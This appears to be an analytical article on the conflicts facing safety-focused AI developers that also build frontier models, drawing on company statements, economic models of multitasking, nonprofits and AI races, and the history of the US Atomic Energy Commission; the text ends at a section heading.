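# Risks when safety-focused organizations also build frontier AI

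## What a safety-focused AI developer is, and where its aims can conflict

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Only a few companies build such systems, and some were founded to try to make advanced AI safe. A safety-focused developer is an organization that states AI safety as a founding purpose and also builds frontier AI. Its staff try to make AI systems more capable and to find out how those systems could do harm and how to prevent it. The two kinds of work can help each other, since people who build a system are well placed to study it. They can also conflict, because the same managers divide the money between them, choose the release date and decide whether the system is safe enough.

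### DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. *DeepMind and Google*, by the journalist Hal Hodson, describes the company's mission as to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. In *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*, Hassabis (2019) wrote of answering the world's biggest questions "by understanding and recreating intelligence itself". Neither statement mentions safety, so DeepMind fits the definition only loosely. But its founders did have the danger in mind. Legg told an interviewer in the company's early years that AI was his number one risk for the century. Before Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders negotiated an agreement on who would control artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that can do intellectual work at least as well as a person.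 Google later merged DeepMind with its Brain laboratory, and Google DeepMind now says it is working to ensure that AI "benefits everyone", with "a holistic approach to responsibility and safety".

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research company, with $1 billion in promised donations. OpenAI (2015) gave the goal as advancing digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders could not predict when human-level AI would come within reach, but they wanted there to be a leading research institution at that point that would put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. In OpenAI's 2018 Charter, the mission became to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

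Anthropic followed in 2021, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, with a team that had worked on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. Anthropic (2021) introduced itself as "an AI safety and research company" and announced $124 million from investors led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. From the start, Dario Amodei described the goal as research that would let the company both build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and deploy them in a way that benefits people.

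### The case for building

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the fullest case for a safety organization building frontier AI. Its central argument is that safety researchers need access to large models. Large models differ in kind from small ones, and their abilities sometimes change suddenly as they grow, so a safety method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Some of the most serious dangers may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods also work only with large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers against a list of written principles. Anthropic also expected that if large models are very dangerous, only work on them could produce convincing evidence of it.

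All this shows that safety researchers need frontier models, but not yet that they need to build them. Anthropic argued in a footnote that querying another company's model is not enough, because researchers who want to examine a model's internal computations or retrain it need the model itself. That is true of ordinary customer access, but the footnote does not address the possibility that another developer might let outside researchers work on its models directly. The argument for building is much weaker if developers can arrange such access.

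Another argument for building frontier models is that it gives a developer influence. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". A company with a leading model can set an example in how it tests and releases that model, and lawmakers have reason to consult it. In 2023, Anthropic planned to promise publicly that it would develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. Such a promise constrains a company only if it could otherwise build the model. Whether rivals follow a careful developer is an empirical question that comparisons across developers can help answer.

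Another argument for building is that someone less careful would do it anyway. In a passage from an Anthropic text quoted by kouteiheika, a forum commenter, the company called its position a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. The bet succeeds only if rivals are close enough that the technology would arrive at about the same time without the careful developer. The safety research and influence that the developer gains must also outweigh any speed its entry adds to the race, and the developer must stay careful once it has investors and customers.

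On this reasoning, building is a means, and founders should be ready to give it up. OpenAI's leaders once spoke in those terms. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which criticizes the company's restructuring, quotes its president, Greg Brockman, as saying that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start assisting it, if that project comes close to AGI first.

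### The case against building

The most direct objection to starting a safety-focused AI developer is that it adds a competitor. Hassabis had hoped to gather the best AI researchers in a single team, according to a *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind. OpenAI's founding ended that hope. Speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Mallaby said that Musk had tried and failed to buy DeepMind, then set up a rival with Altman that they presented as more virtuous than profit-making Google. Anthropic became another competitor six years after OpenAI's founding. The founders of both companies could argue that others were building frontier AI anyway, but each new company also made that argument stronger by adding another developer.

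Anthropic's leaders wrote in 2023 that they must avoid a situation in which research motivated by safety speeds up the deployment of dangerous technology. As an example of restraint, they said they had trained the first version of their model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Mallaby's account, if right, shows the limits of such restraint. The *Book review* relates that OpenAI released ChatGPT rather hastily after a false rumor that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. This is one second-hand account of one decision, but it describes a plausible way for a company to speed up its rivals while holding back its own product.

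Money is the next difficulty, because frontier models need enormous amounts of computing power and donors have not paid for it. *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* traces the effect on OpenAI, which created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Microsoft's investment grew from $1 billion to more than $13 billion by 2024. Late that year, other investors put in $6.6 billion on the condition that the money would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional for-profit business. Anthropic took investors' money from the beginning and raised a further $580 million in 2022 for experiments on large models. Google funds DeepMind, though Hassabis and Suleyman once spent years trying to become independent of Google, with a $1 billion pledge from the investor Reid Hoffman, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). By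 March 2026, DeepMind was the only major AI developer not preparing to sell shares to the public.

Investors who expect a return do not necessarily oppose safety work, because customers may refuse to buy unreliable systems and accidents can bring lawsuits or strict regulation. OpenAI says in *Our structure* that its present form ensures that its mission and its commercial success "advance together". The legal scholar Nicholas Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, accepted that companies may have some profit motive for safety, but argued that fierce competition can distort the calculation. A company bears the whole loss from a delay but only part of the loss from a disaster that harms everyone.

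A developer also has to judge its own work. The people who know most about a new model are usually those who have spent months making it, and their employer's income depends on releasing it. In *Anthropic*, a note on the company's essay, the researcher Andy Matuschak wrote that the essay did not discuss the incentives of the founders, funders, employees or the organization itself. He thought all of them would face strong pressure to accelerate, and that a claim to resist it needed a longer defense. The complaint is fair, because the essay explains at length why frontier research is useful but says little about why this company would stay careful while doing it.

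### Four conflicts

The objections so far concern whether a safety organization should build frontier AI. Once it does, the tension between its aims appears in four kinds of ordinary decisions.

Safety work and product development can conflict because they compete for limited money, skilled people and computing time. For example, the chips that train a developer's next product could instead run safety tests on its current one. The conflict is milder where safety research also improves the product. Anthropic's essay mentions reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. This method made models both better behaved and easier to sell. Research that looks for flaws in such methods has a weaker commercial case, so it is probably most at risk when budgets tighten.

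Even a developer with plenty of money may lack time for safety testing. After ChatGPT appeared, Hassabis told Mallaby "this is war", and Mallaby concluded that the incentives to release AI gradually had collapsed. Under those conditions, a safety team that asks for another month of testing is asking its employer to delay a release while competitors move ahead.

An AI developer that judges the safety of its own models has a conflict of interest, like a builder who inspects the wiring in the houses he sells. The builder may be honest and competent, but each fault he reports costs him money. AI developers do much of their own inspection under a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers they test for and what they will do when they find them. A typical framework names a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets out the protections the developer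 must have in place before releasing a model with that ability. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. In its submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an international scheme for reporting on AI risks, OpenAI described testing models for chemical, biological and cybersecurity dangers before release. Publishing a framework gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to, but the company writes the rules, can revise them, and largely decides whether a model has passed.

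The fourth group concerns advice to the public and lawmakers. Governments depend on AI developers for advice because few other people have seen the newest systems, so they cannot easily tell whether a recommendation serves the public or the developer. Chris Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that OpenAI was pressing Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. Hassabis has called for a standards body within the US government, similar to the one that oversees American stockbrokers, according to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*. Both proposals may be good policy, but they come from companies that the rules would bind and whose smaller competitors might find compliance harder. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI accepted a responsibility to be clear about its positions and advocacy, which makes its interest visible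 but does not remove it.

A developer's safety and commercial aims would be harder to reconcile if safe AI proved practically impossible. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its role would then be to gather the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world could prevent the development of dangerous systems. Its leaders would have to tell governments to prohibit the company's main line of business.

### Dual mandates, separation and drift

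Other institutions have faced these problems under a dual mandate, which is a duty both to advance an activity and to guard against its dangers. Congress, for instance, required the US Atomic Energy Commission to promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. A safety-focused developer takes on its two duties by choice, and has more freedom to redefine them later than the commission did.

The usual remedy is functional separation, which means having different bodies, or units that do not answer to each other, promote a technology and judge its safety. A safety team inside a company does not meet that standard if its head reports to the executive who sets release dates. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) contains a weaker arrangement. The company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues, but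 the same directors weigh those interests on other business. State officials evidently thought the conflict was real enough to need a rule. Judging how well such controls work requires evidence on boards and trusts.

Mission drift is a lasting move of an organization's actions away from its stated purpose, and it can't be judged from changes in wording alone. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely". Ebrahim, who found the deletion in a tax filing, took it as a sign that profit now came before safety, but the new wording closely matches the mission already stated in the 2018 Charter. The 2015 announcement has changed too. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) both quoted it as saying that AI should be as widely distributed "as is possible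 safely", but the copy now on OpenAI's website lacks "safely". These edits are a reason to look closely at what the company did, but establishing drift would require evidence about its staffing, testing and releases.

### Why no one kind of evidence settles the question

At most three organizations fit the definition, and their choices affect one another. Musk wanted to buy DeepMind before he helped found OpenAI, people who had worked on OpenAI's GPT-3 started Anthropic, and a rumor about Anthropic may have led OpenAI to move faster.

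The ideal comparison for a safety-focused developer would be a company with the same staff, money and starting date but no founding concern about safety. No such company exists, so nobody can observe whether an ordinary company in OpenAI's place would have released ChatGPT earlier or later than OpenAI did, or whether Anthropic's researchers would have done the same safety work elsewhere. Much of what the public knows about safety-focused developers also comes from the companies themselves.

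Government agencies with dual mandates have longer histories and more open records than AI developers, but they did not have to raise billions of dollars from investors. Research on nonprofits covers many more organizations, but few of them handled anything as expensive or potentially as dangerous as frontier AI. Because these bodies of evidence have different weaknesses, agreement between them would be stronger evidence than any one of them alone. Economists can model the comparison developer that doesn't exist in reality, but they have to make assumptions about what developers want and what they know about their rivals.

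## What economic models predict

Economists have studied organizations with two jobs for more than thirty years, mostly with teachers, factory workers and civil servants in mind. Their models cannot show on their own what OpenAI or Anthropic will do, but each result depends on particular conditions, and researchers can look for evidence on whether AI developers meet them.

### When only one task is easy to measure

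A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores may raise scores but make teaching worse, because teachers have a reason to drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) used this example in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* to introduce a general model of workers with several tasks. In older models, pay motivated work and divided risk between worker and employer. When a worker has several tasks, pay also affects how the worker divides attention among them, so a stronger reward for one task can harm performance on another.

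Sometimes it is better not to tie pay to performance. Holmstrom and Milgrom described a homeowner who wants a builder to work carefully and finish on time, but who can measure only lateness. If the payment depends on the finishing date, the builder puts all his effort into speed. If careless work is worthless to the homeowner, a fixed payment is better, as long as the builder is willing to do a reasonable amount of work anyway. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought this explained why home remodeling contracts seldom reward punctuality, even though delays are common. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality more easily, and their contracts often do reward punctuality.

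Capability work at an AI developer is like teaching to the test in that its results are easy to measure. A new model can bring benchmark scores, customers and revenue within months. Much safety work helps only by preventing accidents, and nobody can count how many it prevented.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this could play out. Call the effort that an organization puts into capability work t₁ and the effort it puts into safety work t₂. The rewards for one more unit of each are α₁ and α₂. They include money and anything else that managers and staff care about, such as prestige or a clear conscience. Holmstrom and Milgrom allowed for such motives when they assumed that teachers would teach some thinking skills without extra pay. Suppose the total cost of effort is

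½t₁² + ½t₂² + γt₁t₂

The first two terms make each additional unit of either kind of work cost more than the last. The third term links the two kinds of work. If γ (gamma) is positive, capability work makes safety work more expensive, for instance because both need the same chips. If γ is negative, capability work makes safety work cheaper, for instance because it produces the models that safety researchers need to study.

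The organization adds effort to each task until the next unit would cost as much as it brings in. That gives two conditions, α₁ = t₁ + γt₂ and α₂ = t₂ + γt₁. Solving them for safety effort gives

t₂ = (α₂ − γα₁)/(1 − γ²)

The table keeps the reward for safety at 0.6 and varies the other two numbers. Its last column shows a separate body that does only safety work for the same reward.

| γ | Reward for capability work | Capability effort, combined body | Safety effort, combined body | Safety effort, separate body |
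|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.667 | 0.267 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.933 | 0.133 | 0.6 |
| −0.5 | 0.8 | 1.467 | 1.333 | 0.6 |
| −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.733 | 1.467 | 0.6 |

When γ is 0.5, raising the reward for capability work from 0.8 to 1.0 halves safety effort, even though nobody cares less about safety. When γ is −0.5, the same change increases safety effort, and the combined organization does more than twice as much safety work as the separate one.

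### Whether capability work makes safety work cheaper

The second condition is equivalent to t₂ = α₂ − γt₁. A separate safety body does no capability work, so its safety effort is α₂. A combined body with the same α₂ does less safety work if γ is positive and more if γ is negative. Much of the dispute over safety-focused developers is in effect about the sign of γ. Anthropic's claim that safety researchers need large models implies that γ is negative, while critics who expect product launches to take chips and staff away from safety testing are assuming that it is positive.

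Both can be right about different kinds of work. Research on how large models behave needs large models, which capability work produces. But in the last weeks before a release, the same engineers may have to choose between fixing the product and testing it for dangers. A developer could therefore have a negative γ over several years and a positive one in the month when it decides whether to release.

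Customer demand for AI that is both capable and safe is not enough to show that commercial incentives favor safety. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, the best reward depends on whether each task makes the other easier or harder for the worker, and a link between the tasks' benefits to the employer has no similar effect. Customers can raise α₂, the reward for safety, by paying more for a safer product, but only if they can tell which product is safer. OpenAI's statement that its mission and commercial success "advance together" would need evidence either that safety and capability work make each other easier, or that customers can identify safer products and will pay more for them.

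A negative γ also does not by itself show that a safety organization must build its own models. Suppose γ is −0.5 and another company does 1.0 units of capability work. An outside safety body with full access to that company's models could get the same cost saving and would supply 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 units of safety work. That is less than the combined body's 1.47 units but much more than the 0.6 units a body without access would supply.

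Safety-focused developers can still be useful when γ is positive, because they may care more about safety than the companies they compete with. With γ at 0.5 and a capability reward of 1.0, a developer whose reward for safety is 0.3 does no safety work, while one whose reward is 0.95 does 0.6 units, as much as the separate body in the table. For founders choosing between starting a safety-focused developer and leaving the field to ordinary ones, the relevant comparison is between 0.6 and zero. For lawmakers who can decide where safety judgments take place, it is between the same people working inside a developer and outside one.

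An employer who values both tasks can protect the one that is hard to measure by weakening the reward for the other. If B₁ and B₂ are the values of another unit of capability work and of safety work, and the employer can measure capability work exactly but safety work not at all, the best reward for capability work in this example is

α₁ = B₁ − γB₂

With γ at 0.5 and safety work worth twice as much as capability work, the best reward for capability work, α₁, is zero. But AI developers don't have an employer like the one in the model to set α₁. It is largely determined by customers, investors and rivals, who bear only part of the loss from a disaster.

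The example measures effort on safety rather than how safe the model is, and a more capable model may need more safety work to be equally safe. It also holds γ and both rewards fixed, but a developer's success can change what its staff want.

### Splitting the jobs

Holmstrom and Milgrom also asked how an employer should divide many small tasks between two workers with identical abilities. They found that the employer should make only one worker responsible for each task. One should get the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong rewards, and the other should get the tasks that are hardest to measure, with weaker rewards and a lighter load. The employer can then pay the first worker for output without drawing anyone's attention away from quality.

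This is close to an economic argument for functional separation, but it assumes away the disputed possibility that work on one task makes another easier. In this part of the article, an hour spent on one task always makes an hour on another harder. Holmstrom and Milgrom listed this among their model's simplifications, and they also warned that employers cannot always separate tasks. A factory cannot make one worker responsible for speed and another for care when both operate the same machine. Building a safe AI model may be similar, since the choice of training data and methods affects both what the model can do and how it behaves. Testing a finished model is easier to assign to someone else.

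When employers cannot measure good work, they can use rules instead of rewards. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that employers should restrict workers' outside activities most when performance in the main job is hard to measure, and they saw the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a sensible response to this difficulty. A safety framework can work the same way. A rule against releasing a model before certain tests are complete reduces what staff can gain by neglecting the tests, even if nobody knows how much good the tests do.

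Such a rule works only if the developer still follows it after finishing the model and spending the money. In *The Internal Organization of Government* (1993), the economist Jean Tirole analyzed a similar problem, in which a public enterprise starts a large project, such as a nuclear power program, and later needs more money to complete it. A government that weighs every cost and benefit will complete the project whenever the benefits exceed the remaining cost, even after a huge overrun, because it can't recover what the enterprise has already spent. The managers know this, so they have less reason to control costs.

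Tirole's solution was to pass control to a finance ministry after an overrun. The ministry considers only cost, so it stops some projects that a government weighing costs against benefits would complete. Stopping them looks wasteful afterwards, but the threat makes managers more careful at the start. The arrangement works only if the ministry has some independence. If a prime minister regularly takes over its decisions, a single decision-maker is again weighing costs against benefits, and managers no longer face the threat.

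Suppose a developer has just paid to train a model, and the model does badly in safety tests. Executives who weigh all the remaining costs and benefits may release it with a few added protections, and engineers who expect this have less reason to build safety in early. They would have more reason to do so if a body that considers only safety took control when a model failed. But if the chief executive can overrule that body, the engineers will plan for what they expect the chief executive to decide.

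### Organizations with several missions

Staff also care about their reputations. In the same paper, Tirole argued that promotion, reelection and future jobs often motivate officials more than formal pay schemes do. Suppose an official's visible performance is talent multiplied by effort. If employers expect effort, they treat good results as a sign of talent, so the official has a reason to work. If they expect no effort, they learn nothing about talent from the results, so the official gains nothing by working. Both situations can persist because in each the official's behavior confirms what employers expected.

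People with two tasks tend to neglect the one that future employers ignore. Tirole gave the example of universities that select students on mathematics grades. Students then neglect Latin, so Latin grades become a poor guide to ability and universities have good reason to keep ignoring them. He also quoted the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who wrote that diplomats took little interest in embassy security and that engineers at the Tennessee Valley Authority cared more about efficient power generation than about the environment.

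An official who values two missions equally may still concentrate on one. If success in either task is enough to prove high ability, a second success adds nothing to the official's reputation, so the safest choice is to put all available effort into making one task succeed. Splitting effort makes more sense when only success in both tasks proves ability.

If outsiders don't know which task an official is pursuing, they give less credit for success and less blame for failure, so the official works even less hard. Tirole called this a fuzzy mission. In *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole developed the theory for government agencies. They found that pursuing several missions weakens officials' incentives, and that fuzzy missions are a greater problem. As a result, agencies with several missions receive less autonomy.

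A safety-focused developer risks making its managers' performance harder to judge if its founders describe capability work as part of the safety mission. When a release is delayed, outsiders may not know whether the managers were being careful or had technical trouble. Managers can also justify a fast release by saying that staying at the frontier serves safety.

Dewatripont and colleagues also found that specialization raises officials' incentives and that professionalization gives an agency a sense of mission. Tirole gave the example of the US Federal Trade Commission, where lawyers emphasize the legal side of a case and economists the economic side, perhaps because each group wants to impress its own profession. A profession of AI safety researchers could have the same effect inside a developer if its members valued careful testing and could see who had done it. Confidentiality would weaken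 this effect, because work that outsiders cannot examine does little for a researcher's reputation.

These models describe individual officials who want to appear competent. They leave out sincere commitment to a mission, which safety-focused developers hope to find in recruits. They also treat a split between missions mainly as a problem of motivation, so they offer little insight into a developer whose staff work extremely hard on both.

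### Why opposed advocates can find more evidence

Giving someone a one-sided job can also help a decision-maker who wants full information. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) presents a theory of this, which Tirole had outlined in his lecture. In court, for example, the prosecutor and the defense lawyer each argue one side, and nobody expects either to be neutral.

Applied to an AI developer, the argument concerns a chief executive who can release a new model, cancel it or keep it in testing. She releases it if she receives only evidence for release, and cancels it if she receives only evidence for cancellation. If she receives both kinds of evidence or neither, she keeps the model in testing.

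Suppose she asks one neutral investigator to look for both kinds. Each search lowers the investigator's payoff by 1 and succeeds 60% of the time. The investigator gains 10 in reputation if the work leads to a decision and nothing if the model stays in testing. One search is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 on average. Two searches lead to a decision only if exactly one of them succeeds, which happens 48% of the time, so they are worth 4.8 − 2 = 2.8. The investigator stops after one search because a second discovery might cancel out the first.

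Now suppose one advocate gains 10 if the company releases the model and another gains 10 if it cancels. Each wins if he finds evidence and the other does not, which happens 24% of the time, so each expects a net gain of 2.4 − 1 = 1.4 from searching. Both advocates therefore search, and the chief executive hears both sides. Tirole showed that when a search succeeds more than half the time, a single investigator of this kind never searches for evidence on both sides, however high the rewards.

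The advantage of having more than one investigator comes from basing their rewards on the decision made. If the chief executive could pay for each piece of evidence instead, one investigator would do just as well. A developer that paid its testers for every confirmed flaw would come close to this, but it would still need a way to reward careful work that found nothing.

Advocates hide evidence against their own side, which Tirole noted can lead to too much compromise. If one side conceals something damaging and the other finds nothing, the decision-maker keeps to the middle course, although the full evidence would have justified a change. At an AI developer, this danger is greatest on the product side, because its engineers know the model best. A safety advocate therefore needs independent access to the model as well as the right to object.

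Tirole also assumed that the person at the top makes the best decision on the available evidence, but a chief executive whose company needs revenue may not. The theory does not require the advocates to work for different organizations, so a developer could apply it internally. But a safety team is a poor advocate for stopping a release if its bonuses and shares gain value when the release succeeds.

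### Why a founder may choose the nonprofit form

A founder who cares about safety may worry about how the organization will act once money is at stake, and supporters may worry about how the founder will act. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann, whose explanation of nonprofits starts from such worries, defined a nonprofit as an organization that may not distribute its profits to the people who control it. This restriction helps when customers or donors cannot easily check what they are getting for their money, because the people in charge gain less by cheating them.

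*Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) turned this idea into a simple model. An entrepreneur collects payment before choosing the product's quality. No court can verify the quality, so a contract can't guarantee it. Lowering quality saves money but also hurts the entrepreneur by an amount, b, through a damaged reputation or a bad conscience. The owner of an ordinary firm keeps each dollar saved, while the founder of a nonprofit can spend it only on things like better offices or shorter hours, which are worth a fraction, d, of a dollar in cash.

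If quality q costs ½q² to produce, the ordinary firm chooses q = b and the nonprofit chooses q = b/d. If b is 0.3 and d is 0.5, the ordinary firm provides quality of 0.3 and the nonprofit provides 0.6. Customers expect this and will pay the nonprofit more, so even a selfish founder may choose the nonprofit form. A founder who cares more about quality will usually find it even more attractive. Glaeser and Shleifer extended the argument to employees and donors.

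This fits OpenAI's beginnings fairly well. Its founders wanted donations and scarce researchers, and neither donors nor recruits could write a contract that required OpenAI to benefit humanity. Nonprofit status made the promise more credible because the founders could not simply take the profits.

Glaeser and Shleifer pointed out that nonprofit status is worthless as a commitment if the founder can collect the money, convert the organization into an ordinary company and keep the profits. They thought American law made the commitment fairly credible because it restricts how a converted organization can use its earlier profits, although some abuses occur. They also concluded that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit, since the founder gives up more as profits grow. A nonprofit that expects frontier AI to become enormously valuable should therefore expect growing pressure to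 become a for-profit company.

The founder in Glaeser and Shleifer's model needs no outside capital, so the model leaves out the first pressure OpenAI faced, the need to pay for computing power long before there were large profits to distribute. Also, most of the people whom careless AI might harm pay the developer nothing, so unlike the model's customers, they cannot reward a credible promise of safety by paying a higher price.

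Even when profit is limited, a founder may want to move fast for the fame of being first, or out of a sincere belief that speed serves the mission. Weak control by owners can also leave power with senior staff. In *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, Glaeser (2002) saw significant signs of capture by elite workers in hospitals, museums, universities and the church. He judged that these organizations still performed their basic missions reasonably well, probably because they faced competition. Studies of nonprofits are a better test of how differently they behave from companies.

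### Races between developers

None of these models includes a rival who might release first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, where each team can move faster by taking fewer precautions.

Each of n teams has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu). Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for full precautions. A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

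In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. The value of e ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e to the team. Against this, the cut makes a disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway, at a cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

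s = μ/(en)

so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least as large as en. More teams and more hostility both increase the danger. A larger μ reduces it, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved their race model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the chance of disaster calculated from their formulas. Dropping all precautions gains a team as much as the capability gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams when μ is 1, and a quarter of that gap when μ is 4.

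| μ | Teams | Hostility | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

In every case, teams are safest when they don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leader that can see a rival close behind takes risks to stay ahead. With μ at 1 and low hostility, teams are safer if they know everyone's capability than if they know only their own, but with μ at 4 they are safer knowing only their own.

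More teams usually mean more danger, but the last two rows contain an exception. When skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, only weak teams cut corners. With five teams, the winner is less likely to be weak.

The finding about knowledge is in tension with calls for AI developers to publish more, but it concerns only what teams know about capability. Teams in the model already predict their rivals' precautions correctly, which real developers can't do. Information about precautions might therefore reduce the pressure to race by showing a cautious developer that its rivals are being careful too. Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy can interfere with building trust.

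### What happens when a cautious team enters

Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same level of hostility (e), so a newcomer in their model is an ordinary competitor. With μ and e both set to 1, adding a third team to two that know neither their own nor each other's capabilities raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. Safety-focused founders would object that they are not ordinary competitors. The results below apply the same rules to a different kind of newcomer.

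| Change to the two-team race | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| A third team like the others enters | 67% |
| A third team enters that wants only to prevent a disaster | 54% |
| A third team enters that always takes full precautions | 50% |
| A team that always takes full precautions replaces one of the two | 12% |

The third row shows the least expected result. A team that wants only to prevent a disaster gives up some safety to beat its less careful rivals, because with full precautions it would almost never win. In equilibrium its safety level is 0.68, and it wins 14% of the time. The other two teams respond to the third competitor by cutting their safety levels from 0.50 to 0.43. Each team is making its best choice given what the others do, but the danger is greater than if the newcomer had stayed out.

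A newcomer that always takes full precautions wins less than 4% of the time. The other teams lower their safety slightly, to 0.48, and the two effects almost cancel out. It is far better for the newcomer to replace a careless team. The cautious team then wins a third of the time, and its only remaining rival can maintain a safety level of 0.82 because it no longer faces a reckless competitor.

These figures hold for only one setting of the model, but they show that the result depends heavily on whether a safety-focused developer adds a serious competitor or replaces one. "Someone else would build it anyway" is a good argument for entering if the other developer then drops out or never starts, but a weaker one if it carries on. In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to success. Keeping that promise would reduce the number of teams.

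A newcomer might also change the race for everybody. When no team knows any team's capabilities, the danger depends only on μ/(en). Going from two teams to three increases n by half, so hostility would have to fall by a third to bring the danger back to where it was, perhaps because the newcomer persuades its rivals to accept common standards. Safety research could also return the chance of disaster to 50% if it cut the slowdown from full precautions by a third for every team. The other teams would need to be able to use the newcomer's methods, so a developer that keeps its best safety techniques to itself weakens its case for entering.

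Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that their model left out differences in hostility between teams, partial knowledge of capabilities and the gradual course of a real race. The race in their model also ends with the first success, whereas AI developers release one system after another, so customers and governments can respond to a bad release before the next one, and rivals can learn from it. The model also treats each team's capability as independent of the others'. Anthropic started with people who had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, so its founding may have weakened OpenAI while adding another competitor.

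## The Atomic Energy Commission, 1946 to 1975

For twenty years from 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. Economic models predict that such an agency will tend to neglect safety, because new reactors are much easier to measure. The AEC left extensive records, so historians can check what it did when its duties conflicted.

*Containing the Atom* (Walker 1992) covers 1963 to 1971. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's safety work, sponsored the book, but Walker had full access to the files and often criticizes the AEC severely. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle 2025) is the first detailed account of the law that broke up the AEC, and it follows the agency's successors into the early 1980s.

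### Three jobs for one agency

Congress created the AEC in 1946, mainly to make and test nuclear weapons. Civilian uses of nuclear energy were a secondary goal, and the government kept a monopoly on the technology. Five commissioners appointed by the president ran the agency by majority vote.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended that monopoly. Congress wanted commercial nuclear power quickly, partly because it feared the Soviet Union would develop it first. Congress told the AEC to continue its weapons work, encourage private companies to use nuclear energy, and write rules to protect the public from radiation. AEC officials worried from the start about writing too many rules. Commissioner Willard Libby warned in 1955 that the new technology might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

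Only one congressional committee oversaw the AEC. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, drafted nuclear legislation and by the early 1960s authorized the AEC's entire budget. Chet Holifield, a California congressman and one of the committee's leaders, thought the AEC was moving too slowly. In 1956, he and Senator Albert Gore proposed that the government build six reactors itself. The House narrowly rejected the bill, but the AEC now knew that its overseers wanted reactors soon.

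The Joint Committee sometimes strengthened safety reviews. In 1956, the AEC's regulatory staff supported a permit for an advanced reactor although an outside panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, was more cautious. Congress responded the next year by requiring the panel to review every reactor application and publish its advice. But the Joint Committee wanted growth as much as the AEC did, so it was a poor check on any bias they shared.

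### A safety staff under the same commissioners

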